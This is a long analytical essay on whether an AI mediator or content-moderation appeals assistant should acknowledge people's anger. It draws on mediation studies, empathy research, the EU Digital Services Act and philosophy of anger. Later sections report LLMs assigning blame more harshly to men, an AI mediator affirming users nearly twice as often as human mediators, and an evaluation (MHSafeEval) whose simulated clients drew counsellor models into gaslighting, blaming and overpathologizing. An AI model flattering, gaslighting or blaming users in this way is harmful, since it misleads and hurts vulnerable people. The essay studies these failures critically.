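The first study covered small court cases and surveyed 269 people. When mediators reflected emotions and interests more, people were more likely to say that the other side had taken responsibility and apologised. They also became more confident that they could talk about the conflict and make a difference, and that the court cared. But reflecting had no significant effect on whether they reached an agreement, or on any of the outcomes the researchers measured months later. Asking the parties for their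 own solutions was the only strategy associated with more agreements.

Even the short-term benefits are uncertain. People whose mediators reflected more were not significantly more likely to say that they themselves had apologised, although both sides ought to report an apology if one was made. Perhaps reflecting helps people notice apologies they would otherwise miss. But the researchers tested eleven measures of people's experience and attitudes and found a significant link with reflecting for only two, so those links may be partly due to chance. Reflecting also made no significant difference to whether people thought the mediator had listened to and understood them, even though it is largely meant to make people feel heard and understood.

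The second study, the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in Child Access Mediation* (2016), looked at parents in custody disputes. It covered 135 cases and 270 people, according to the Maryland Judiciary's summary, *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*. Parents whose mediators reflected more reached fewer agreements, but they were more likely to say that the other parent had listened to and understood them. They also became less dismissive of the other's views and more confident that they could work together. When the researchers phoned about six months later, these parents reported more improvement in their ability to discuss concerns and raise their child as a team. No other strategy had a significant effect on how parents' attitudes had changed by then.

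Reflecting may have led to fewer agreements because it doesn't involve problem-solving. It didn't make parents less likely to end up with a consent order, a court order based on terms they both accept. When mediators both reflected and asked parents for solutions, the combined effect on agreement was positive. This supports the last of the five steps, since a mediator who names feelings but never returns to the issue may leave people on better terms but without a deal. That trade might be reasonable for parents, but it would be a poor one for two strangers arguing over a jersey.

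The studies did not randomly assign mediators to reflect more or less. *What works in alternative dispute resolution*, the journal version of the small-claims study by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, describes its design as "quasi-experimental" for this reason. Mediators may reflect more when parents are stuck, for example, which would make reflecting look worse than it is. The researchers also lost touch with more than half of the parents before the six-month call. And they recorded whether a mediator named a feeling but not whether the mediator got it right, so their results can't show how much harm a wrong guess does.

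The custody study also suggests a risk for an AI that polices tone. When mediators did more "directing", parents saw them as less respectful and were more likely to file hostile motions against each other in the following year. Directing included telling people how to behave when they swore or shouted, but also explaining one parent to the other and taking a parent's side, so policing tone may not have caused these results.

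### In front of the other side

A second objection is that naming a feeling can make someone vulnerable to their opponent. If the AI gets the jersey seller to admit being worried about reviews, the buyer learns that threatening to post more of them will work, and may keep a screenshot of the admission. Wolters Kluwer's *Mediation as a Megaphone* describes another danger, which its author learned from experience. Mediators encouraged people to talk through their issues together without anticipating how much emotion this would release, and some participants became too overwhelmed to think.

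One solution is to talk to each side privately, as mediators often do. An AI could do this easily because it could chat with both parties at once. But in the Maryland custody cases, parents who spent more of the mediation in private sessions thought better of the mediator, thought worse of their chances of working with each other, and became more hopeless. In the small-claims cases, more private time went with feeling more powerless and less satisfied. Private time made no significant difference to whether the parties reached an agreement in either study.

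A likely reason is that when a seller confides in the mediator, the buyer still hasn't heard them. However, the custody result rests on few cases. Among the parents researchers reached later, private sessions took up only 2% of the time on average. Mediators may also separate people when things are going badly, and the researchers' adjustments for hostility may not have fully accounted for this.

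A sensible compromise would be for the AI to name in the shared chat only the feelings a person has already shown there. The jersey seller has already shown anger, so naming it reveals little. If the AI suspects that the seller is frightened of losing the business, it could ask the seller privately and get permission before mentioning it to the buyer. Even this may be too risky if one person is afraid of the other. Maryland doesn't send custody cases involving abuse to mediation, so the benefits of mediation found there may not apply to such cases.

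### Putting feelings into words in the laboratory

Psychologists call naming an emotion "affect labelling". The best-known experiment on it, *Putting Feelings Into Words* (Lieberman, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2007), scanned the brains of 30 people as they looked at photographs of emotional faces. Sometimes the participants chose a word for the emotion, such as "angry" or "scared", and sometimes a name that suited the person's gender. Choosing the emotion word led to less activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in reacting to threats, than choosing the name did, and to more activity in a region of the prefrontal cortex that helps control emotion.

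Mediators like to cite this sort of result, but the participants were labelling a stranger's expression and were not in conflict with anyone. In later experiments (2011), Lieberman and other colleagues asked people how they felt while looking at unpleasant pictures. Participants reported less distress when they labelled their emotions than when they just looked, yet they still predicted that labelling would make them feel worse in future. If that expectation is typical, people may not want an AI to name their feelings even when it would help.

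*Effects of Empathic Paraphrasing* (Seehausen, Kazzer and colleagues, 2012) is much closer to mediation. The researchers interviewed 20 people about a real conflict in their lives. After each answer, the interviewer either paraphrased it empathically or silently took notes. People felt less negative and spoke more quietly after a paraphrase, but their heart rates and skin responses went up, so they weren't physically calmer. The study is small, and silent note-taking is a rather cold alternative. Still, the study suggests that paraphrasing can help someone who is angry about a real dispute, at least for a few minutes.

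*Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies of Emotion Regulation* (Nook, Satpute and Ochsner, 2021) found that people who named the emotion an unpleasant picture gave them before trying to think about the picture differently felt worse than people who went straight to rethinking it. The researchers suggest that naming an emotion may make it harder to change. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine reflecting feelings with reappraisal, and according to the Kluwer Mediation Blog, mediation may work partly by helping people reappraise. But the pictures in the study never changed. In a conflict, a seller who says "I'm worried about my shop" may get an answer that gives both buyer and seller a reason to see things differently.

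### Feeling heard by an AI

Reflecting could also fail because people don't care whether a machine understands them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak tested this in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (2024). Participants described a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers labeled each reply as human or AI, sometimes falsely. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard if they believed a reply came from an AI.

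The AI seems to have done well partly because it offered emotional support and was slower than the human writers to make practical suggestions. Those writers weren't trained mediators. The chatbot was also an early one, so current models may well write better replies, but better replies wouldn't necessarily reduce the effect of the label.

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same penalty across nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote all the replies, but people found them more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. They also valued a "human" reply less if they suspected the writer had used AI. The label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. An AI mediator may therefore do better to show it has understood ("You're worried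 about the shop. Is that right?") than to claim that it feels for the seller.

Yu, Berg and Zlatev argue that acknowledging someone's unpleasant feelings earns trust because it seems to involve a sacrifice, such as spending time or risking having to help. People may give an AI less credit for doing the same because they assume that its attention involves no sacrifice.

The penalty doesn't always cancel out the AI's advantage. In *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate Than Expert Humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which replies came from AI. However, they were judging replies to other people's troubles, and people may care more about who is answering when the troubles are their own.

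Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested an AI as a mediator in an imaginary conflict. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with roommates over chores, noise and guests by talking for eight to ten minutes with either the AI or a professional mediator. On a five-point scale, trust in the AI rose from 2.80 to 3.47 and trust in the human mediators from 3.09 to 3.73, so the AI gained about as much trust as the professionals. But the AI also affirmed what users said nearly twice as often as the human mediators did, and reflecting what users say becomes a problem when it turns into agreeing with them.

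Neither the AI nor the professionals made the students significantly more prepared to understand their roommates. That is a serious gap, because mediators hope that someone who feels heard will start to listen. Most of the AI studies gave a sympathetic reply to one person alone, whereas the parents in Maryland more often said that the *other parent* had understood them. An AI could get closer to that by asking the jersey buyer to say in their own words what the seller is worried about, and then asking the seller whether the buyer is right.

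## The case for staying out of people's feelings

An AI that asks the jersey buyer to describe the seller's worries assumes the buyer wants to talk about them, but a buyer who came for a refund may not. People who bring a dispute to a mediator have agreed to get help with the dispute, not to let the mediator work on their mood. They can refuse, but if the AI is the only mediator available, they may think refusing will count against them.

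Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators, all of whom explain at the start what mediation is and what they expect of the parties. Anyone who dislikes the sound of it can leave. But a person whose post a platform has removed chose neither the process nor the platform's assistant, and just wants the post back.

Responding to emotion can also be unfair. Suppose two buyers send the same screenshot of the same listing, but one writes politely and the other swears. They have equally good claims to a refund. If the AI gives the angry buyer more attention, the polite one loses out for being polite. If it favours the polite buyer, it rewards people who write well or aren't much bothered by losing $75. Either way, people will eventually learn which tone works and fake it.

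Being angry also doesn't make someone right. The buyer and seller in the jersey dispute were both furious, so an AI couldn't use their anger to tell whether the listing promised a Bryant jersey.

### Noticing anger without taking sides

These arguments support neutrality between the parties more strongly than they support the stricter kind that ignores emotion. A mediator can acknowledge both people's anger without taking sides. For example, an AI could tell the buyer and seller, "You're each angry that the other called you dishonest. I can't tell from this chat what the listing said."

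A rough test of impartiality is to swap the parties and ask whether the mediator would have said the same thing. A mediator who tells an angry seller "You sound worried" but tells an equally angry buyer "Please keep this civil" fails the test.

Human mediators work hard to stay out of people's feelings. Mae, a mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, aims to be "the thermostat, not the thermometer", which means setting the tone of the room without reacting to other people's emotions. She still has to notice those emotions to do this.

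Another mediator, Caleb, described a case in which neutrality broke down. A school had asked him to help with violent clashes between Central American and Armenian students, and he brought in a junior mediator, Jose, who shared a background and language with the Central American students. Jose chatted with them in Spanish slang, got caught up in the emotion and started telling them what they had done wrong. The Armenian students withdrew, and the mediation stalled. They withdrew even though Jose seems to have been scolding the other group, perhaps because a private conversation looks like favouritism whatever is said in it. The problem was that Jose joined in with the students' feelings and then passed judgment, not that he noticed those feelings.

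Software that ignores everyone's mood can still help one side. Garcia Ayala and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which a program displays each side's demands and the range in which they might agree. If a lawyer who wants to wreck the talks makes an absurd demand, the program plots it like any other, and agreement looks further away. Nobody has built this program.

### One appeal from removal to decision

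The case for leaving feelings alone is strongest in content moderation, because a person who appeals wants a decision and doesn't need to reconcile with anyone. Deciding an appeal is closer to a judge's work than a mediator's. Lina, another of the mediators, thinks AI could replace judges but not mediators, because a judge weighs evidence while a mediator has to build trust and deal with emotion.

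Suppose the jersey buyer lives in the European Union and posts the review calling the seller a crook on a large social platform. The seller reports it as defamatory and the platform takes it down. The Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) sets out what must happen next, and emotion can enter at every stage.

The platform must first send the buyer a statement of reasons. Under Article 17, it must give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automation, explain which law or rule the review broke and why, and describe how to challenge the decision. Soothing language for an annoyed buyer is no substitute for these reasons. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok's notices say only that a post violated the Community Guidelines. Users can press a button to appeal, the participant said, but "what happens after that, you don't know".

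The buyer then writes the appeal. Appeals are free under Article 20, and the buyer has at least six months to file one. Most people would cool down in that time without help from an AI, but many will write immediately. This buyer writes, "You're protecting a thief. The listing said Bryant, here's a screenshot, and your own rules allow honest reviews. Are you people stupid?"

An AI that sorts appeals could pass on the two claims and the screenshot, and leave the insults out of its summary. The reviewer should still be able to read the original, in case the AI has missed something. A filter for hostile language would be riskier. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes a message whose writer repeats an earlier insult, explains what provoked it and accepts that acting in anger was wrong. Perspective, a widely used tool for detecting abusive language, gave the message a toxicity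 score of 0.8 out of 1, so a platform that put "toxic" appeals last could overlook an apology.

The platform must then handle the complaint in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", and must reverse its original decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds. Article 20 doesn't require the complaint to be polite. But the qualified staff who must supervise the decision on the complaint may feel less generous towards someone who has just called them stupid, which is a good reason to show them the summary first.

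The platform must then tell the buyer what it decided and why. In *Fair Moderation Process*, a chapter of a legal commentary on the Act, Husovec (2024) interprets this as requiring at least a proper response to the user's objections. If so, a reply that sympathises with the buyer but never mentions the screenshot isn't enough.

If the platform had left the review up, the seller could have appealed in the same way, as Husovec explains. So the platform has to be fair to both the buyer and the seller, even though it is talking only to the buyer. If it tells the buyer "You had every right to be furious", it is also commenting on the conduct of the seller, who never got a chance to answer.

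A buyer who loses can go to an outside dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The decision isn't binding, but the platform pays the body's fees if the buyer wins, and the buyer pays little or nothing either way. Husovec thinks outside review is necessary because a company that writes its own rules and has a stake in the result can't interpret them impartially. An unemotional assistant doesn't change that, although it may make the company look more impartial than it is.

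### Should an apology help?

Reddit's volunteer moderators can ban people from their communities and must let them appeal. The moderators Atreja and colleagues interviewed were more likely to lift a ban if the user apologised or tried to explain what had led to it, and less likely if the user blamed the moderators or sent abuse. One said that when a user responds with insults, "that's just where the conversation ends".

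It's easy to sympathise with the moderators, who are unpaid, get a lot of abuse, and want to know whether the user will break the rules again. But a ban appeal can raise two separate issues: whether the ban was a mistake, and whether someone who did break the rules should get another chance. Remorse is relevant to the second but a poor guide to the first, because a person who did nothing wrong has nothing to apologise for and has more reason to be angry. Moderators do get things wrong. One told the researchers that a user may have been banned because the moderator "simply did not get the joke".

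AppealMod, the system Atreja and colleagues built, puts everyone through the same process whatever their tone. When a banned user appeals, a bot replies with a link to a form. The user has to copy out the reason for the ban, describe the rule in their own words, explain what they did and why, and say how they might act differently in future. They also choose which of five comments the community should allow. The bot hides the appeal until the user finishes the form. A human moderator then reads it, talks to the user if necessary and decides.

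The researchers tested this for four months in 2022 in r/pics, a community of more than 29 million people. They randomly assigned banned users to AppealMod or to Reddit's usual process. About 70% of the AppealMod group gave up before finishing the form, including 91.3% of those whose appeals Perspective rated as toxic. Yet the moderators granted roughly as many appeals in the AppealMod group as in the other.

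This result is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to stay out of people's feelings. The bot didn't soothe or scold anyone, the moderators read far less abuse, and about as many people got back in. But the experiment can't show that the process was fair to angry people, because it measured success by the moderators' decisions. A furious user who had done nothing wrong might have abandoned the form, while without it the moderators might have rejected the same user for being rude. The number of successful appeals would be the same in both cases.

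The form isn't entirely neutral either, because asking how someone would behave differently assumes that they misbehaved. In an early trial, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, even though the ban message gave a reason. The researchers responded by making users copy out the reason. If a platform sometimes bans people by mistake, the form should also ask, "Do you think we got this wrong, and if so, why?"

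### What explanations do

Research on procedural fairness looks at why people accept decisions that go against them. It usually finds that they care about having a say, consistent rules, respectful treatment, and an authority that seems sincerely concerned about them. In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) tested whether this holds on social media. They surveyed 10,487 people who had recently broken Twitter's rules on hate, abuse or the promotion of self-harm, and tracked whether they broke the rules again.

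Only one in ten of the people behind these violations said they had posted the tweet because they lost their temper, though they could give as many reasons as they liked. About a third thought the tweet was appropriate, and 18.5% said they were defending themselves or someone else. An AI that tried to calm all these people down would not address why most of them posted, and those who thought their tweet was appropriate would still need to know which rule it broke.

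How people judged the process also had more to do with whether they thought Twitter had treated them fairly (a coefficient of 0.52) than with whether they agreed with its decision (0.35). People who felt fairly treated were less likely to break the rules in the next 90 days, but the link was tiny (about −0.05), and the model explained only 3% of the variation in later violations. Only 5.6% of the people who saw the invitation started the survey, so it probably missed those who were too disgusted with Twitter to answer.

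Other studies support explanations more directly. Katsaros and colleagues report that Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found in 2019 that Reddit users who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have later posts removed. An earlier study by some of the Twitter researchers found the same for users who received information about a platform's rules in the week after a removal. People may have learned the rules, or some may have learned how to get around them.

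Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, also looked at tone, using 11.8 million Reddit removal messages from 2021 to 2025. They estimated whether each user then complied (kept posting without repeated removals), withdrew or kept breaking the rules. Compliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.045 higher after a message from a bot than after one from an individual moderator, and 0.078 higher than after one from an account the moderators shared. They call this an "impersonality advantage". People may find it easier to accept a rule from a machine because the decision doesn't feel like a personal judgment.

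The bots may have done better because they handled easier cases. More than half of their messages dealt with account problems, such as an account being too new, which a user can fix by waiting. Bots also did better within each type of violation, which weakens this explanation, but they may still get the simpler cases of each type. Being impersonal also didn't always help. Users withdrew most after messages from the shared accounts, perhaps because they couldn't tell whom they were dealing with and saw no point in arguing.

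Warm messages and messages that explained causes were associated with slightly fewer repeat violations. Longer messages were associated with more, especially when the content was harmful or illegal. When messages addressed the user directly in a friendly way, fewer people withdrew but more kept breaking the rules. Zhou and colleagues didn't control who received which message, and most users in every group had almost no repeat violations, so this is weak evidence at best. It favours a short, civil message that gives the reason.

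### Can an AI treat people equally?

All this assumes that an AI can be even-handed. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that many are not. They used LLMs to write 1,298 gender-neutral descriptions of bad behaviour, had other models check them, and turned each into a first-person request for advice. In one, the narrator has spent money meant for feeding the bees in an apiary they run with a partner, and asks whether their reaction was reasonable. Each story had one version beginning "I am a man" and another beginning "I am a woman". Ten LLMs answered both, and another LLM scored the answers for things like blame and empathy.

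In the stories about couples, all ten models were harsher on men. On average, they put the whole blame on the narrator 23 percentage points more often when the narrator was a man. GPT-5.4 did so in 90% of cases for men and 68% for women. Answers to men contained 3.3 more punitive words and scored 0.4 higher on a five-point scale of how serious the model made the situation sound. Answers to women devoted 9 percentage points more of their content to empathy with the narrator. In stories about public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, the gap in full blame shrank to 6 points and the seriousness scores barely differed.

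The scores seem fairly reliable. A second LLM agreed with the first on the direction of 97.5% of the gaps, and three human judges mostly agreed with the scoring too. But the stories about couples changed the partner's gender along with the narrator's, so the models may have been reacting partly to a woman being the victim. The public stories changed only the narrator's gender, which might be why their gaps were smaller. Si and colleagues suggest instead that a public quarrel gives a model less opportunity to talk about insecurity or poor communication. Each story also came only from the person who had behaved badly, so the results may not carry over to mediation in which both sides speak. Newer models may do better, although within one family the larger models were more biased, and letting a model reason before answering didn't reliably help.

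Some of the bias lay in how much understanding the models offered, so an AI that says less about feelings when handling disputes has fewer chances to be unfair. But the models also assigned blame unequally, which an AI could do without expressing any sympathy. A better safeguard is to hide people's gender when it doesn't matter, as in most moderation appeals. Developers can also swap the genders and check whether the answer changes, and mediators can apply the same test to their own remarks.

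Sixteen of the 21 mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of an AI that could support a session without taking over. Some wanted it to take notes or list the issues, while one, Ivy, wanted a "tone-meter" that would rephrase angry remarks. But even practical help can tilt a negotiation. Lina described a case in which talks got stuck on a settlement figure that an AI had suggested. Garcia Ayala and colleagues also worry that an AI might judge a calm abuser reasonable and a distraught victim unstable. If an AI is liable to misread emotion like this, it shouldn't let emotion affect how it judges the case.

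### When silence feels like contempt

Someone who writes three furious paragraphs and gets back a numbered list may conclude that nobody read them. The Twitter survey suggests this is a real danger. Katsaros and colleagues asked about seven aspects of treatment, and feeling respected had the strongest correlation with thinking the process was fair (0.64), followed by understanding the reason for the decision (0.61). The correlation for believing that Twitter treats everyone the same was 0.49. The researchers were surprised that respect mattered so much, since nobody at Twitter had spoken to these people, and they suggest that not being spoken to may itself have felt disrespectful.

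An AI can answer this objection by acknowledging the complaint once and then deciding based on the evidence and the rules. If the buyer wins, the reply could be: "You're angry that we removed your review when you had proof of what the listing said. Your screenshot shows that the listing named Bryant, and our rules allow criticism based on fact, so we've put the review back."

If the buyer loses, the first two sentences can stay the same. The rest might say that the screenshot comes from a different listing and explain how to take the case to an outside body. Keeping the same opening stops the acknowledgement from hinting at the result or seeming like consolation for losing. For someone who appeals calmly, the opening needs only a small change, from "You're angry that" to "You say that". Both people then know that somebody has understood their complaint, and neither gets a better hearing because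 of their tone.

One sentence of acknowledgment is probably enough for a buyer who mainly wants a review restored. It is less likely to satisfy separated parents in mediation, because they have to make the decision themselves and keep talking to each other afterwards. The Maryland parents whose mediators reflected more were still getting on better six months later. They might have lost that benefit if their mediators had acknowledged each of them once and moved on to the holiday schedule.

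## The case that anger carries a complaint worth hearing

A mediator who acknowledges a separated parent's anger once and then moves on to the holiday schedule also skips the question of whether the parent was right to be angry. Suppose a father agreed in mediation to collect his daughter Ella at five on Fridays. Last Friday, for the third time since September, he didn't come or ring, and Ella waited on the step for an hour. Her mother is furious. The mediator, or an AI doing the same job, tries to calm her down so that the parents can plan December.

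The case against calming her starts from the idea that in her anger she is making a claim, that the father owed Ella something and broke his word. He could admit it, deny it or explain what happened. But if the mediator treats her anger only as something to reduce, the father doesn't have to answer, and she leaves with the same grievance and no more reason to expect him next Friday. If mediators do this routinely, the people who are wronged most often will lose the most, and they tend to have less power to begin with.

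Someone could dispute any of these steps, and the last is the shakiest, because the angrier person is sometimes also the more powerful one.

### Anger as a claim

Srinivasan's *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) gives the fullest philosophical defence of the claim that anger carries a complaint. If a friend betrays you, being disappointed implies that you wish they hadn't, while being angry implies that they *shouldn't* have. Anger therefore presents what happened as a wrong, and people can ask whether it was one.

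Anger is apt, in Srinivasan's sense, only if there was a real moral violation, the angry person knows about it, and they are angry because of it and in proportion to it. Ella's mother's anger seems to meet these conditions. It would not if she got angry at everything the father did and the missed Friday were only the latest excuse, or if one late pick-up left her furious for life. If he had been in hospital, her anger would have been understandable but mistaken, because he wouldn't have wronged anyone.

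A mediator can take anger seriously without assuming it is justified. In Srinivasan's everyday example, a friend is angry because "you were late again!" and the other person replies that they had said they would be late. They are arguing about whether the anger fits the facts, which evidence can settle.

Telling someone that their anger won't help changes the subject. Srinivasan imagines an unfaithful lover who warns that getting angry will only lead to more cheating. Even if the warning is accurate, it is a second wrong, because it treats the betrayed person's anger as a practical nuisance. A sexist who calls an angry woman shrill also changes the subject, because he attributes her anger to her character and ignores what anyone did to her.

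An AI could make a polite version of this mistake. "It sounds as though Fridays are a stressful time for you" is warm and may be true, but it focuses on the mother's stress and leaves out the father. An AI that reflects a feeling surfaces the complaint only if it also says what the feeling is about, as in "You're angry because, as you see it, he broke an agreement."

Srinivasan argues that apt anger has value even when it makes things worse. She compares it to appreciating beauty, which is more than knowing that something is beautiful. A person who knew about every injustice, always acted correctly and felt nothing would be missing something. Anger is also a way of asking other people to recognise a wrong. A victim who has to choose between being aptly angry and improving their situation therefore faces a second injustice, which Srinivasan calls "affective injustice".

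Srinivasan's main example is a 1965 debate in which the writer James Baldwin described what slavery and racism had done to black Americans. The conservative William F. Buckley largely accepted the description but urged black Americans to be pragmatic and warned that a radical confrontation would meet with a fight. A missed custody handover is a much smaller matter. Srinivasan also accepts that there may be a moral reason not to get angry when the anger would harm other people, and a custody dispute always involves a child. Still, a mother who suspects that raising her voice will make her look like the difficult parent faces a minor form of the same choice between expressing her anger and avoiding its consequences.

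### Nussbaum's case against anger

Martha Nussbaum rejects most of this in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016). Like Aristotle, she thinks anger includes the idea that it would be good for the wrongdoer to suffer in some way. She then asks what the suffering is supposed to achieve.

An angry person may want payback because they think it makes up for the harm, a belief Nussbaum regards as a kind of magical thinking. Ella's mother might feel that the father deserves to lose Christmas with his daughter after missing three Fridays. But that wouldn't bring back the Fridays, and Ella would lose a Christmas with her father.

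The mother may instead feel humiliated and want to bring the father down, perhaps by getting everyone to agree that he is the worse parent. This could work, because lowering him would raise her by comparison. Nussbaum objects on moral grounds that it turns a problem about a child's weekends into a contest over rank.

Nussbaum argues that someone who sees this will turn from the past to what would make things better. She makes an exception for "transition-anger", the thought that something is outrageous and must not happen again, with no wish for anyone to suffer. She also accepts that ordinary anger can alert people to a wrong and motivate them to act, though she doesn't think it is a reliable guide to what they should do.

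Srinivasan writes that Nussbaum and the philosopher Glen Pettigrove also make a practical argument against anger, warning that it drives away potential allies, aggravates conflicts and hinders just outcomes. Pettigrove cites studies suggesting that moral anger distorts judgment. He writes that someone angry about work is more likely to come home and kick the cat, and more likely to believe the cat deserves it. An angry parent could similarly come to believe that a forgotten lunchbox was left behind on purpose.

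Nussbaum's case against anger is near its strongest when parents have separated. They have to cooperate for years, their child often hears them quarrel, and the easiest way for one parent to hurt the other is through the child. If anger usually leads to payback, a mediator has good reason to calm it quickly.

Srinivasan replies that angry people often want recognition more than revenge. If a friend betrays me, I may want her to understand the pain she caused, and understanding it may hurt her. That doesn't mean I'd be satisfied if she broke her leg. Ella's mother may likewise want the father to imagine that hour on the step. This seems right about a lot of everyday anger, although custody disputes surely involve plenty of vengeful anger too.

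For an AI, Nussbaum's and Srinivasan's views differ less in practice than they seem to. Transition-anger still includes the complaint, so an AI following Nussbaum's argument should still convey the missed Fridays, but it has reason to drop the demand that he lose Christmas. The two philosophers would probably disagree about a message that states the facts without any of the feeling. Nussbaum could be content with it, while Srinivasan would think it had lost part of what the mother had to communicate.

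### Who pays for the calm?

Legal critics of mediation have argued since the 1980s that pressure to be reasonable does the most harm to people with less power. Trina Grillo, a law professor who had worked as a mediator, applied this argument to family mediation in *The Mediation Alternative* (1991). California required separating parents who disagreed about custody to try mediation before a court would hear them. Grillo objected that this made people speak in a setting they hadn't chosen, under unwritten rules of behavior. Mediators discouraged talk about the past and about fault. When they allowed anger, they tended to treat it as something to get out of the way.

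Grillo thought discouraging anger in mediation was especially bad for women who had learned not to show it. A woman leaving a marriage may only just have begun to feel entitled to her anger when a mediator signals that it is unhelpful. In some Californian counties, the mediator could also make a recommendation to the judge if the parents didn't agree, so parents had a strong reason to seem cooperative. Grillo argued largely from cases and theory. Defenders of compulsory mediation responded that it should be fixed rather than abandoned.

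Richard Delgado and colleagues had made a related argument about race in *Fairness and Formality* (1985). They held that prejudiced people are less likely to act on their prejudices in a courtroom, where the rules and ceremony remind everyone to treat each other as equals. An informal meeting has fewer reminders. They thought the danger was greatest when one party has much more power than the other and the dispute touches on private life, and they wanted to keep informal methods mainly for people of similar standing.

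The *MetroCourt Project* (Hermann, LaFree and colleagues, 1993), a study of small claims in New Mexico, gave this some support. Claimants from ethnic minorities got less money in mediation than white claimants did, but the difference disappeared when both mediators also came from minorities. The minority claimants were nevertheless relatively satisfied with mediation, so asking people whether they liked an AI mediator may not show whether it treated them fairly.

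Delgado's explanation depends on people forgetting their courtroom manners, which an LLM doesn't have. An AI's bias also won't always work against the party the legal critics had in mind, since the models that Si and colleagues tested were harsher on men.

The anthropologist Laura Nader makes the broadest attack. In *Controlling Processes*, Nader (1997) describes how ideas can control people, and one of her three examples is how people come to want harmony instead of justice. *Harmony, Peacemaking, and Power* explains her term "coercive harmony" as pressure on people or groups to limit disputing. Nader saw the growth of mediation in the United States as mainly a reaction against the 1960s movements that had won people legal rights and better access to the courts. Reformers said informal settlement would relieve overloaded courts of minor cases, but the cases they had in mind included consumer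 complaints and complaints about the treatment of women.

The argument doesn't depend on mediators having bad motives. Many plainly want to help, and a claim about the motives behind a whole movement is hard to test. Nader (2001), in *The Underside of Conflict Management*, objects that informal settlement rests on a picture of law that leaves out the parties' unequal power. An AI that gently asks both parents to stay positive relies on the same picture. If only one parent has been keeping to the agreement, the AI is asking much more of one than of the other.

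Going to court has some of these problems too, since the richer parent can usually afford more litigation. Mediation also doesn't have to silence people, since reflecting seems to have helped some Maryland parents feel heard by each other. But the critics show that an AI can't treat a drop in anger as a success without checking what happened to the complaint.

### When the calm person is afraid

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the angry parent is the one with the complaint. In an abusive relationship, the angry parent may be the abuser, and the other parent may be very calm.

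Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour in which one person takes over another's life. It can include checking their phone, rationing their money, cutting them off from friends and punishing them for disobeying. There may be little or no physical violence, because the threat of it is enough. It has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015.

StopVAW, a website about violence against women, warns that battered women may not seem frightened in mediation. They are used to working out the consequences of refusing a partner's demands, especially if refusing would mean revealing the abuse. A transcript might record only "Friday's fine, whatever's easiest for you." An AI that scores messages for expressed anger would find none, and might count the quick agreement as a success.

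The abuser's messages can also look harmless. "Nice to see your sister's car outside last night" is friendly from most people, but from a man who has forbidden his wife to see her sister, it means he is watching the house. Analysing the tone would not reveal the threat, because the threat depends on their history. But if she finally loses her temper and swears at him, a tone checker will flag her. Garcia Ayala and colleagues worried about this danger, that AI would judge a calm abuser reasonable.

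Mediators therefore try to find out about abuse before they start. They see each person alone and ask about particular events, since many people who live with abuse don't use that word for it. For example, they ask whether anyone else looks at the person's phone, what happens when the person says no, and whether they would be worried about going home after a session. Mediators also need to keep watching for abuse, because someone may say nothing until they trust the mediator. If mediation goes ahead, they can put the two people in separate rooms and carry proposals between them, which mediators call shuttling.

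Sources disagree about whether mediation should go ahead at all in cases involving domestic violence. Slate's *Breaking Up Is Hard Enough To Do* (2010) argues that keeping victims out of mediation, as Maryland does in custody cases, probably hurts them more than it helps, provided the court screens for abuse, watches for imbalances of power and uses separate rooms where necessary. The alternative may be a trial, and one victim told the writer that, ten years later, her cross-examination was still the worst experience of her life. This is an opinion piece, but it identifies a real drawback of refusing these cases outright. *Addressing Domestic Violence in Mediation* (McCutcheon, 2021) calls for more uniform practice and more research.

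An AI could ask the same screening questions, but it doesn't know who is holding the phone. A partner who reads someone's messages can also read that person's chatbot conversations, so an honest answer could put them in danger. The Family Mediation Council sets standards for family mediators in England and Wales. Its *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) tells mediators to consider safeguarding risks, confidentiality and whether a tool could make them look partial, and to find out what other data the tool can reach and who can see it. It also warns that using AI incorrectly could make conflicts worse, and insists on human oversight.

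Separating couples who use a chatbot on their own have no such oversight. The Family Mediation Council has warned them against relying on AI for decisions about their divorce, according to Family Law's *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI*.

### Turning a complaint into a symptom

A chatbot could do harm while sounding kind. Suppose a woman tells it she is angry that her partner reads her messages. It replies, "It sounds as though trust has been difficult for you. What might help you feel less anxious about being open with him?" The chatbot has turned her complaint about his behaviour into a problem with her personality.

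*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models acting as counsellors could be drawn into this kind of reply. Its seven categories of harm include gaslighting (distorting or invalidating what the user has lived through), blaming (wrongly holding the user responsible for their own distress) and overpathologizing (treating a normal emotional reaction as a disorder). The reply about trust would arguably fit all three.

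One LLM played the clients, using 58 psychological profiles, in conversations of up to ten turns. It also rated how harmful the counsellor's replies were, from 1 to 5. If a conversation scored below 2, the system revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. Across eight models, 91% to nearly 100% of these attempts eventually produced a score of at least 2. For gaslighting, most models were at or near 100%.

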